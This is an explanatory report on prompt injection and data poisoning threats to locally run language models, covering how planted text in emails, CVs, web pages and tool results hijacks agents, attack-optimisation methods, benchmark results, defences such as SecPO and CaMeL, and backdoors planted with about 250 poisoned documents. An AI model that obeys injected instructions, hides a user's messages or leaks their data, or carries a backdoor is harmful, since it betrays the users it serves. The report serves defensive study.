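# Prompt injection and training-data poisoning as threats to locally run language models

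## What runs on the machine, and where an attacker can reach it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one over the internet, on a company's computers, but developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The smaller ones fit on an ordinary personal computer. People run them at home or in an office to keep their words away from an outside provider, to save money, or to work without a connection. Somebody else may still be able to steer a model that runs locally.

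In prompt injection, text that the model reads as data contains instructions, and the model follows them. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The easiest way to see which parts of a local installation each attack needs is to follow one request from start to finish. For example, a user asks a local shopping assistant when order 123 will arrive.

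### One request, from the file to the answer

The user first downloads a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) tested four models, which came as files of 2.8 to 9.1 gigabytes. The model with 9 billion weights took up 5.6 gigabytes, or about five bits per weight, because this version stores each weight at reduced precision. These files contain billions of numbers but no list of the model's behaviours.

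The download can hold more than weights. Ollama, a popular program for running local models, lets a package include a system message (standing instructions that come before the conversation), a prewritten message history, an adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies the main ones) and a chat template, which an attacker can alter too.

The template turns a conversation into one long text that the model can process. Ollama's *Template* documentation shows that every message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and that the template joins the messages with markers between them. The resulting text is the context, which is everything the model receives for one response. If the installation offers tools, the context also includes their descriptions. The *Tool Use* page for LM Studio, another such program, shows this for a function that looks up delivery dates. The function's description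 is inside the system message, before the user's question about the order.

Prompt injection depends on this joining. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with attacks on databases. A programmer can write a database query so that the database never runs stored data as a command. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far. The model learned in training what the markers between messages mean, but nothing forces it to follow that convention.

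The context then goes to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. llama.cpp is one such engine and works on a graphics card or an ordinary processor. Ollama and LM Studio are applications that can use llama.cpp to run models. The engine cuts the context into tokens, passes them through the weights, picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the software also copies the user's words in memory, may write them to disk, and may offer the model to other programs over a network. In July 2026 they counted 32,723 Ollama servers open to anyone on the internet, so attackers can also get in through flaws in the serving software.

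When a user asks for the delivery date of order 123, the model first writes a tool call, a short structured text with the name of the lookup function and the order number. The model cannot run the function itself. The harness, the software that builds the model's context and carries out its tool calls, parses the text, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model then processes the longer conversation and writes a sentence with the delivery date. If the harness cannot parse the call, LM Studio returns it as ordinary text and the function does not run.

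An agent runs this arrangement in a loop. In the sample code of Ollama's *Tool calling* page, the harness keeps running functions and adding their results until the model's output contains no more calls. It checks that each function is on its list, then runs it without user approval. A sample agent from LM Studio is stricter in one respect, since it opens a web address only if the domain is on a fixed list of nine. Such limits are ordinary code, so they hold whatever text the model produces.

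The path ends with a person, who reads the date and plans around it. In an installation without tools, the model's output affects nothing until someone believes it, clicks a link in it or pastes a command from it into a terminal.

An attacker can reach this path without touching the machine in two places: the weights, before the user downloads them, and the context, through any outside text, such as a file, web page or tool result. The delivery lookup returns a tool result, so if the shop's record has a comment field, anyone who can write in that field can write in the model's context.

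### When the attacker acts, and how long it lasts

The taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US standards institute (NIST, 2025) separates attacks on training from attacks on a model already in use, and sorts them by what the attacker must control. Data poisoning requires control over some of the training data. The kind of prompt injection that concerns a local user requires what NIST calls resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the system will take in while it runs. Poisoning therefore happens before the user downloads the model, and the attacker usually doesn't know who will use it. Prompt injection happens afterwards, and the attacker has to get text into a particular installation or into many at once.

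Prompt injection and poisoning differ even more in how long their effects last. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks by the time between the attacker planting something, whether in a prompt, an agent's memory or the weights, and the harm it does. A plain prompt injection does harm in the same model call that reads it. Its effect can last the whole session, since earlier messages stay in the context, and continue into later sessions if the agent saves notes and rereads them. The effect of poisoned weights lasts as long as the weights are in use. Training can give a model a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only with a trigger, such as a word or a date, and can lie dormant through thousands of sessions until then.

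A user can end a prompt injection by deleting the document that carries it and any notes the agent made from it. Every copy of a backdoored checkpoint contains the backdoor, and NIST cites experiments in which backdoors survived both further training by the user and extra safety training. Replacing the weights is the sure way to remove a backdoor.

The terms in this field overlap. NIST uses "data poisoning" for tampering with training data and "model poisoning" for cases where the attacker supplies the finished model. Someone who takes a published model, trains it further on examples that contain a backdoor and uploads the result does both. The outcome is the same for the person who downloads the model, but they have to trust everyone whose text the developer collected in the case of data poisoning, and the uploader in the case of model poisoning.

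NIST also uses "prompt injection" for instructions that the user writes to override the system message, and calls this kind *direct*. It overlaps with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules, for instance to obtain an answer that the developer trained it to refuse. In *indirect* prompt injection, a third party writes the text, and the user is often the victim. The indirect kind is the concern for someone running a model on their own hardware, since they have little reason to defend the machine against themselves. An injected text may well use a jailbreaker's techniques, but it is still an injection because a third party wrote it.

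### A test for unclear cases

If a model's suspicious behaviour stops when all outside text is removed from the context, leaving only what the user wrote, the attack is in the context and is a prompt injection. If the behaviour continues, the weights may be the source.

Many assistants search a collection of documents for passages that match the question and add them to the context, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attacker who adds a few texts to such a collection by editing Wikipedia pages, putting up a website or working as an insider in a company. Each text has one part that makes the search select it and another that steers the model to the attacker's answer. Researchers generally call this poisoning, and *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) classifies it as data poisoning. By the test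 used in this report it is injection, because the weights are unchanged and the model answers as before once the planted passages are removed. NIST also classifies it as indirect prompt injection. The name "poisoning" is still partly apt because planted content can keep working across many queries and sessions, as *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) is harder to classify. The attack needs only one inserted document, worded as an update to existing knowledge. The document contains a false claim and no direct instruction, so the attack fits the definition of prompt injection loosely at best. The test still places it on the context side, and deleting the document stops the attack. But a filter that looks for instructions in documents could miss it.

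A backdoored fine-tune is a published model that an attacker has trained further to insert a backdoor, so its weights carry the malicious behaviour. The behaviour appears when the user types the trigger, even with an empty document folder and no tools. If the trigger instead arrives in outside text, such as an odd phrase in an email, removing the email stops the behaviour, which makes the attack look like prompt injection. To tell the two apart, the user can type the phrase by hand and give the same email to a clean checkpoint. If the typed phrase works and the clean model treats the email as ordinary text, the behaviour comes from the weights. An attack that delivers its trigger this way needs both the altered weights and the outside text, so blocking either one stops it.

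Microsoft, in a post about its research on detecting backdoors, separates the code that runs a model from the model's weights. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model file or its metadata so that loading the model runs it, before anyone has typed a question. This malware is neither prompt injection nor poisoning, because ordinary code does the damage and the model need not produce any output. Stripping the context would not help, so by that test alone the attack would count as poisoning; one also has to ask whether the harm passes through the model's output. Malware scanners and carefully designed file formats are the first defence.

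The evidence on the file-reading code for GGUF, one common format, is fairly reassuring. Ibrahim and colleagues ran that code more than 12 million times in 24 hours, on valid files and mutated versions of them. It never crashed, and no malformed model loaded. They add that flaws may exist outside the cases they covered. The result doesn't apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model is a well-formed file and loads normally.

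### Three reference set-ups

A local model's exposure to attack depends on what it can read and what its harness can do. Three set-ups cover most of the range.

| Set-up | What enters the context | What the output can do | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline chat | Only text the user writes | Appear on the screen | Someone drafts a letter to their landlord and asks for a politer version |
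| Offline document assistant | The user's text and files from outside | Appear on the screen | A small firm asks for a summary and a score of each CV it has received |
| Connected agent | The user's text, files, web pages, messages and tool results | Start tool calls that read files, change them or use the network | An assistant reads incoming email and puts appointments in a calendar |

The first two are standard uses of existing software. According to LM Studio's *Offline Operation* page, chatting with a model or with documents doesn't need the internet, but finding and downloading models does. So even a machine that is now kept offline either downloaded its model earlier or received the file from another machine that had, and a poisoned checkpoint would arrive at that point.

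In David C's CV example, a candidate hides a line of text in the CV that instructs the model to approve the application, and the recruiter's software passes it to the model with the rest. If the model has no network access or tools, the hidden line can at most distort the score on the screen, though that may be all the candidate wants.

A model connected to the web does not need much hardware. Ollama's *Web search* page builds a small search agent on a model with 4 billion weights. The function it uses to fetch pages returns each page's title, main content and links, so whole pages written by strangers enter the context of a locally run model. LM Studio can give a model wider access by connecting it to tool servers, which are add-on programs that offer functions to the model. Its *Use MCP Servers* page warns that some of these servers can run arbitrary code, read local files and use the network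 connection.

The same checkpoint can run in all three set-ups, and a user can switch between them in seconds. Pasting a stranger's email into an offline chat makes it an offline document assistant for that request, and turning on a web search tool makes it a connected agent. The model is still local in both cases, because "local" describes where the computation happens. The harness and the user's habits determine what the model can read and do.

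## How instructions hidden in inputs take over a model

A user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has come in. The inbox contains a marketing email with an attacker's hidden instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant follows the instruction and summarizes the other messages. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

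A test scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains every step of a prompt injection: the attacker plants text, the model reads it, the model follows it, the harness carries out the tool call, and the result harms the user or reaches the attacker. The attack fails if any of these steps fails.

### From planted text to harm

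Planting an instruction takes little skill or access, because anyone can send an email, submit a CV or write a product review that an assistant will later read. The text can also be invisible to people. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected more than 15,000 instructions aimed at AI systems from real web pages and server responses. About 70% were in places that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. Placement also affects how often an injection works. In one test from *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), an agent built on GPT-4o followed 38.8% of injections in randomly chosen places and 77.1% in places the attacker ranked highly.

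The harness then adds the text to the context, and how it prepares the text affects how often the model follows injected instructions. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages with real injections to summarise. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its markup. Many local search tools pass on only a page's main text, which removes instructions hidden in comments but also removes the structure that might have helped the model treat any remaining instructions as part of a page.

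Most research concerns the next step, whether the model follows the text, but the harness matters too. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of attacks on agents that work through a command line. Its main harness is very simple and lets the model write one shell command per turn. The researchers repeated 456 cases in which an attack had worked there, using the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents. The attack worked again in only 102 cases (22%). Part of that drop may be chance, since an attack that works once doesn't always work again.

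The last step may or may not involve sending something back to the attacker. In the email scenario it doesn't have to, because the missed deadline is the harm. Stealing data requires a way to send it out. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked a shopping agent which reviewers liked a screen protector. Planted text told the agent to email the user's address to a stranger, and one of the models did so.

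### Why the model follows the wrong text

In 2022 Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro showed that asking a model to disregard its earlier instructions could make it do so. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in outside content, could compromise a whole application. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, summarise this history and trace the attacks to the models' strong tendency to follow instructions in ordinary language. Developers train this tendency into models because it makes them useful.

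The chat template's markers offer only partial protection. As *SecPO* explains, well-written software can keep text in a document from becoming a real marker, but it can't stop an attacker from writing something that resembles one. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report, participants often forged message boundaries, earlier turns of the conversation or the model's own reasoning. Fake reasoning succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, the highest rate among the 27 strategies the researchers identified.

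Better markers would still leave a problem, because users often want the model to act on what it reads. A programmer who asks an agent to install a package expects it to follow the setup steps in the package's documentation, and an attacker can add one more step. In INFUSE, OpenAI's GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as steps it had to take before it could finish the job. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would usually have been satisfied.

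Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, measured attention in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, while it processed injections. Attention is how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. In the middle and later layers, successful injections attracted much more attention than failed ones. The outcome behaved like a threshold, with the model confident whether it complied or refused, and uncertain only in borderline cases. Experiments that artificially changed the attention supported this explanation. A threshold would also explain why a slight rewording can make a failed attack succeed.

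Some instructions are also easier to recognise as attacks than others. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested models that turn industrial documents into structured records. GPT-4o followed 30% of the injections that told it to ignore part of its instructions, but all of those that told it a piece of information was wrong and needed changing. Correcting a document is normal work for such a model, so an instruction to do so doesn't look like an attack.

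### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a public competition to find out how often agents follow planted instructions, and published the results in March 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon helped. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

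The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 the model used tools such as email or shopping functions, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots. Each scenario fixed the user's request, where the attacker's text would go and the harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the model had taken the action and a second model judged that the reply to the user showed no sign of the attack.

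About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often in scenarios with tools (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). General ability was a poor guide to resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking have similar scores on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini.

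Kimi K2 Thinking, at 4.8%, was one of four open-weight models in the competition. The others were DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 VL 235B and SecAlign 70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist injection. Dziemian and colleagues describe the open-weight models as generally less robust than the rest of the field, and attacks on DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded at least once in every scenario where it was tested. The smallest of the four, SecAlign, has 70 billion weights, so none of them would fit on an ordinary laptop.

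The researchers then tested whether attacks that work against one model also work against others. They ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two more. Of these attacks, 53% worked against Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those from the competition because every attack had already worked against at least one model.

Attacks transferred mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the sampled attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker who beats a strong model can expect the same attack to work on many weaker ones. One family of 63 near-identical attacks, based on the claim that the model was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

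Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because the conditions favoured the attackers. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which tool call they needed to trigger, including details such as the ID of an email. The organisers also asked providers to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. A real attacker who emails a stranger usually doesn't know which model will read the message, which tools that model has or what the user will ask.

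The rates also don't measure how often attacks happen, because their denominator is the number of attempts by people trying to win a prize. A user's risk depends on how much hostile text reaches the model, which could be none or a lot.

Even as a bound, the figures need care. They leave out attacks that did harm but failed to hide it. With those included, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly double its official rate. The figures also count each attempt separately, and an attacker may get many. If attempts were independent, a 0.5% chance per attempt would give a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Attempts are rarely independent, because a text that fails once will probably fail again. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a 2026 paper with a small test on a model of 1.5 billion weights, estimates a 99.8% chance of at least one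 success in ten attempts, which drops to 93.6% if the attacker resends the same prompt each time.

### Are models that people run at home easier to fool?

Migdal (2025), in *The security paradox of local LLMs*, argues that local models are easier to manipulate than models such as GPT-5. The post, published by the software company Quesma, reports two tests on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that fits on a well-equipped home computer. In the first, the prompt asked for a small web server with a hidden feature that would let a visitor run code on it. The model wrote the dangerous code in 95% of 100 runs with the best prompt, and in 86% of 800 runs with other versions. The second test began with a burst of quick questions, then asked for a script containing a disguised command to download and run code. This attack succeeded 43.5% of the time. In a few spot checks, GPT-5 resisted the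 first prompt and complied with the second less often.

The prompt behind the 95% figure openly asked for the unsafe feature in the user's own message, so the model did what its apparent user wanted. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the model would follow a sentence in a document against the user's wishes. The second prompt disguised its purpose, but it also came from the user's side. The results apply most directly to a developer who pastes a stranger's text into the chat as if it were their own, since the model then cannot tell the two apart. A few spot checks on GPT-5 are also not enough to compare local and commercial models.

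Other tests of small models seem to show the opposite. Jaiswal and colleagues ran 94 fixed prompts on ten open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Six of the models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, failed on none of the prompts. Among the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B failed on 71.3% and Gemma 3 1B on 62.8%.

A score of 0% in this study is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks. Mistral 7B and Phi-3 often returned nothing, and the study counted empty replies as safe. The study used prompts meant to elicit forbidden content, so it didn't test whether planted text could take over a tool. The result also depended heavily on the prompts. Llama 3.2 3B, which had resisted all 94 of these, complied with 36 of 73 jailbreak prompts in another part of the study. Watson and colleagues, using documents and different instructions, got a Mistral 7B model to comply 83.8% of the time.

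A more basic weakness of fixed prompts is that real attackers can change theirs. *IterInject*, published in May 2026, automates those changes. The method first disguises an instruction, for example as an error message, and gives the text to the target agent. A program classifies the outcome as success, partial success, detection or no reaction, and explains why. A second language model uses that explanation to rewrite the text, and the loop repeats. The attacker sees only the agent's behaviour.

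On the InjectAgent benchmark, standard prompts succeeded against four models 0% to 3.6% of the time. IterInject raised this to between 33% and 90%, and needed fewer than three rewrites on average for each target. The rate for Qwen3.5-27B, the most similar of the four to a model people run at home, rose from 3.6% to 64.5%. Gains were much smaller on another benchmark, AgentDojo, where the rate for the same model rose from 26.3% to 32.4%. The targets didn't include any of the small models that scored 0% for Jaiswal and colleagues, so these tests don't show how far those models' rates would rise. But a rate near zero on fixed prompts doesn't show that a model is safe.

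An attacker who guesses which open-weight model a home user runs can download the same model and practise attacking it in private, as often as they like. On AgentDojo, the model that rewrote the attacks had only 8 billion weights, so an attacker can run a model of that size on a home computer too.

The tests closest to the offline document assistant's situation are those by Watson and colleagues from November 2026, which used made-up data sheets, maintenance notes and shipping papers. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights followed the injected instructions in 84% to 90% of trials, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model. Half the trials put the instruction at the end of the prompt instead of in the document, which makes the attack easier. Across all five models, the attack worked 73.2% of the time when the instruction was in the prompt and 57.0% when it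 was in the document.

INFUSE, from October 2026, reports different results for agents. It tests 19 models on 40 command-line tasks combined with 56 attacks, such as stealing a login key or installing a malicious package. A judging model decided whether each attack had worked and whether each task was complete. The table shows the seven open models and some of the closed ones.

| Model | Attacks that worked | Tasks completed when not under attack |
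|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 67.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 92.5% |

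The seven open models and the twelve closed ones have nearly the same average rates, 20.2% and 19.2%. Size doesn't reliably predict the rate either, since the open model with the lowest rate has only 4 billion weights. Some of the weaker models may score low partly because an agent that can't finish ordinary tasks will also fail at some of the attacker's. The true rates may all be higher, because in a sample that people checked, the judging model had missed 24 of the 60 cases in which they thought the agent had complied.

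Some of the newest closed models do better on fixed attacks. In *Where You Inject Matters*, also from October 2026, one standard injection worked at most 2.6% of the time on GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but up to 67% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A home user running a local model therefore has much less protection than the best commercial models offer, but perhaps no less than some others do. The way a model was trained seems to matter more than its size or whether it is open.

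### Training a model to resist

A developer can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text. The harness puts this text in a message with its own role, and the developer trains the model on examples that contain injections. Each example includes a good answer, which does what the user asked, and a bad one, which does what the injection asked. Training makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely. Meta's SecAlign models use this method.

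SecAlign works well against simple attacks. *INFUSE* found that a set of fixed attacks worked 11.5% of the time on an 8-billion-weight SecAlign model, compared with 25.8% on the ordinary Llama model it was based on. Attackers who adapt their text do far better. *SecPO* reports that, with up to 800 attempts per case, they beat a SecAlign-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B in 89.1% of cases.

*SecPO* blames two features of the training. The first is that the examples contain only weak injections. The second is in the mathematics. To keep the model useful, the method also holds it close to its original behaviour, and the original model's behaviour when it reads an injection is to follow it. SecPO changes the comparison, so that the model should respond to a document with an injection as the original would have responded to the clean document. The method scores each possible answer $a$ by how much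 likelier the model in training makes it, given the injected input, than the original model did, given the clean one:

$$s(a) = \log P_{\text{new}}(a \mid \text{injected}) - \log P_{\text{old}}(a \mid \text{clean})$$

Training then minimises $-\log \sigma(\beta\,[s(\text{good}) - s(\text{bad})])$, which pushes the score of the good answer above that of the bad one. The constant $\beta$ scales the difference between the scores, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The older method differs only in that it gives the original model the injected input too.

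The researchers also strengthened the training examples. During training, another model tried up to 240 times to find an injection that worked against the current version, which then trained on the best one. With both changes, the success rate of the same 800-attempt attack against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 89.1% to 12.3%. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded against an undefended Qwen3.6-27B in 81.3% of cases, a SecAlign-trained version in 78.8% and the SecPO version in 8.8%. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed.

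This is the most promising result for local users, since the team released the trained model. The protection works only if the harness places every piece of outside text in the special role, so a user who pastes an email into their own message bypasses it. The researchers also switched off the larger model's step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that use it. The main tests assume that the attacker can't use the model's weights to compute an attack, but an attacker has those weights when the model is open-weight. *SecPO* reports better resistance to such attacks too, and notes that they tend to produce gibberish that a filter can catch.

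### Filtering and marking what the model reads

A content filter checks outside text before the model sees it. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, a 2025 paper, reports that a filter alone reduced the attack success rate from 73.2% to 41.0%. Adding clear boundaries between different kinds of text and ranking them lowered the rate to 23.4%, and the full set of defences lowered it to 8.7%. The filter caught obvious attempts but struggled with those that resembled ordinary content, of which ToxicRAG's false "update" is an extreme example.

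The type of filter makes a large difference. INFUSE tested two general safety models, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, on tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to attack on them. Attack success fell only from 58.2% to about 44%. Developers built these models to spot harmful chat, and an instruction to edit a configuration file isn't obviously harmful. A detector made for injections did much better in *IterInject*, where it cut the success of optimised attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 47.8% to 4.1%. The attacks were optimised before the detector was added, so the figure doesn't show how well it would block text tuned to evade it.

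Users can also leave the text alone and add a warning, which was the most effective of the simple measures in INFUSE. The harness put the user's request in brackets, told the model to follow nothing else, and repeated this after every piece of outside text. Attack success on the difficult tasks fell from 58.2% to 14.3%, compared with about 26% when labelled markers were put around outside text. But the effect on useful work varied, and Gemma 3 12B completed noticeably fewer tasks with the warning.

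A warning is just more text for the model to interpret. In the small test from *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a warning lowered the estimated chance of at least one successful attack in ten attempts from 99.8% to 99.5%. That model had only 1.5 billion weights, and weaker models may be worse at following such a warning. INFUSE used fixed attacks that nobody had adapted to the warning.

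### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Because the model will sometimes follow the wrong text, the third approach limits what the model can do. In the email example, the user asked only for a summary. Before the model reads any email, a harness could use that request to allow only calls that read messages. When the planted text later causes the model to try to mark a message as read, the harness rejects the call.

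CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, applies this idea thoroughly by replacing the usual agent loop with an interpreter and a quarantined model. The rules about which actions are allowed and where data may go come only from the user's request, and outside text can't change them. A 2025 catalogue of related designs, by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, includes planning all the steps before carrying any out and isolating the context that contains untrusted text. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* argues for a similar combination of fixed rules, human approval and tracking of which data came from outside.

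Isolating tool calls from untrusted content can work very well when the tools are clearly separate. AgentDojo has an optional tool filter that does this. With the filter on, *IterInject* succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 0.4% of cases, the same rate as the benchmark's unoptimised prompts. Rewriting the text gave the attacker no advantage because getting the model to comply was no longer enough for an attack to succeed.

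INFUSE built a simplified gate on CaMeL's principle, tested it on five models, and found no such benefit. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks worked 43.0% of the time with the gate and 46.5% without it, a difference within the margin of error. None of the other four models improved measurably either. Progent, which allows only the actions a task needs, did no better, and it cut the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 54% to 17%.

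The likely reason is that INFUSE's agents do everything through shell commands. A rule can easily separate "read email" from "send email", but an agent that has to edit files for its task can also edit them for the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations and didn't test the full CaMeL system. For a home user, this means such rules are easy to write for an assistant with a few narrow functions, but not for a coding agent with a terminal. Like these rules, limits on network access and file permissions work outside the model.

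These designs also can't guarantee that the model's answer is true. A planted line can still change a figure in a summary, just as it can change the score in the CV example. In tests by Watson and colleagues, instructions to falsify information succeeded most often on every task, and even the Claude model followed 45% of them. The researchers recommend checking important facts against more than one source, so that a single altered document can't determine what goes into the record.

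## How a few poisoned documents can backdoor a model during training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens, most of them from web pages. In post-training, the developer uses example conversations and ratings of answers to turn the model into an assistant. Anyone who downloads the model can then train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. An attacker can try to poison the data at any stage. Pretraining data is the easiest for an outsider to reach, because anyone can publish text on the web, while developers usually assemble post-training data in private.

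### How training creates a hidden condition

During training, a program adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it lowers the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The program processes the texts in batches. After each batch it makes one gradient step, a small change to all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch.

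Suppose a few training documents start as normal text, then contain a made-up word (the trigger) followed by random gibberish (the payload). To lower the loss on these documents, the model must give random tokens a higher probability. If it did so everywhere, its predictions on millions of clean documents would get worse, and later gradient steps would reverse the change. Predicting gibberish only after the trigger avoids this conflict. Clean documents never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken its association with gibberish.

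In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Such a backdoor barely affects ordinary behaviour. When the researchers put a different backdoor into a model from Pythia, an open family made for research, the model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests.

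An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data can more directly teach the model to misbehave only when the trigger appears. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues paired harmful questions containing the trigger with harmful answers, and paired an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger with refusals.

The trigger doesn't have to be a fixed string. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models with various kinds of trigger. For one kind, the training examples referred to Joe Biden only by titles and nicknames, and the researchers then used his plain name as the trigger, though it never appeared in those examples. Another kind used a statement that the year is 2027, which is an ambient trigger, meaning one that turns up in ordinary use without the attacker's help.

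### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published a study of whether it takes more poisoned documents to backdoor a larger model, which trains on more clean text. Earlier work had assumed that it does, and had measured poison as a percentage of the training data.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model and data size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each of the 24 set-ups three times with different random seeds, for 72 models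 in total.

The researchers chose gibberish as the payload because they could measure it straight after pretraining, using perplexity. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss above. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so it is higher for random text than for fluent text. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text.

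No model acquired a reliable backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size did from 250, with perplexity rising by more than 200. Charts in Anthropic's summary of the study show that in the runs with 250 documents, perplexity began to climb 45% to 75% of the way through training, or after roughly 110 to 190 poisoned documents. In the runs with 500, it began to climb after 20% to 25% of training, or 100 to 125 documents. The backdoor therefore appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in both cases, and the runs with 100 documents stopped just short of that number.

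The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long. (This is more than the recipe suggests, presumably because the models' tokenizer cut the gibberish into smaller pieces.) The total amount of poison was therefore

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

The 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of them. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-weight model. The attack worked about equally well on both models, although the poisoned share differed by a factor of more than 20.

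### Why the number matters more than the share

When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the data, training on more data does not protect a model. It may help the attacker, because a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to collect the poisoned pages. If an attacker instead needed 0.1% of the data, the rate used in earlier experiments, poisoning the 13-billion-weight model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length, and the requirement would grow with the dataset.

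Researchers don't yet have a full explanation. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the larger amount of clean text. Their second set of experiments offers another clue. They took a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights halfway through pretraining and continued training it with a new backdoor that made it switch from English to German after the trigger. In each poisoned text, they inserted the trigger at a random point and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

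The researchers varied the share of poisoned documents from 0.1% to 5%, and again success depended on how many poisoned documents the model had processed. But packing more of them into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suggest the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. Ten poisoned documents in one batch contribute to only one step, but if they are spread across ten batches, they contribute to ten steps, each building on the one before. A real attacker's documents would almost always land in separate batches, where each has more effect.

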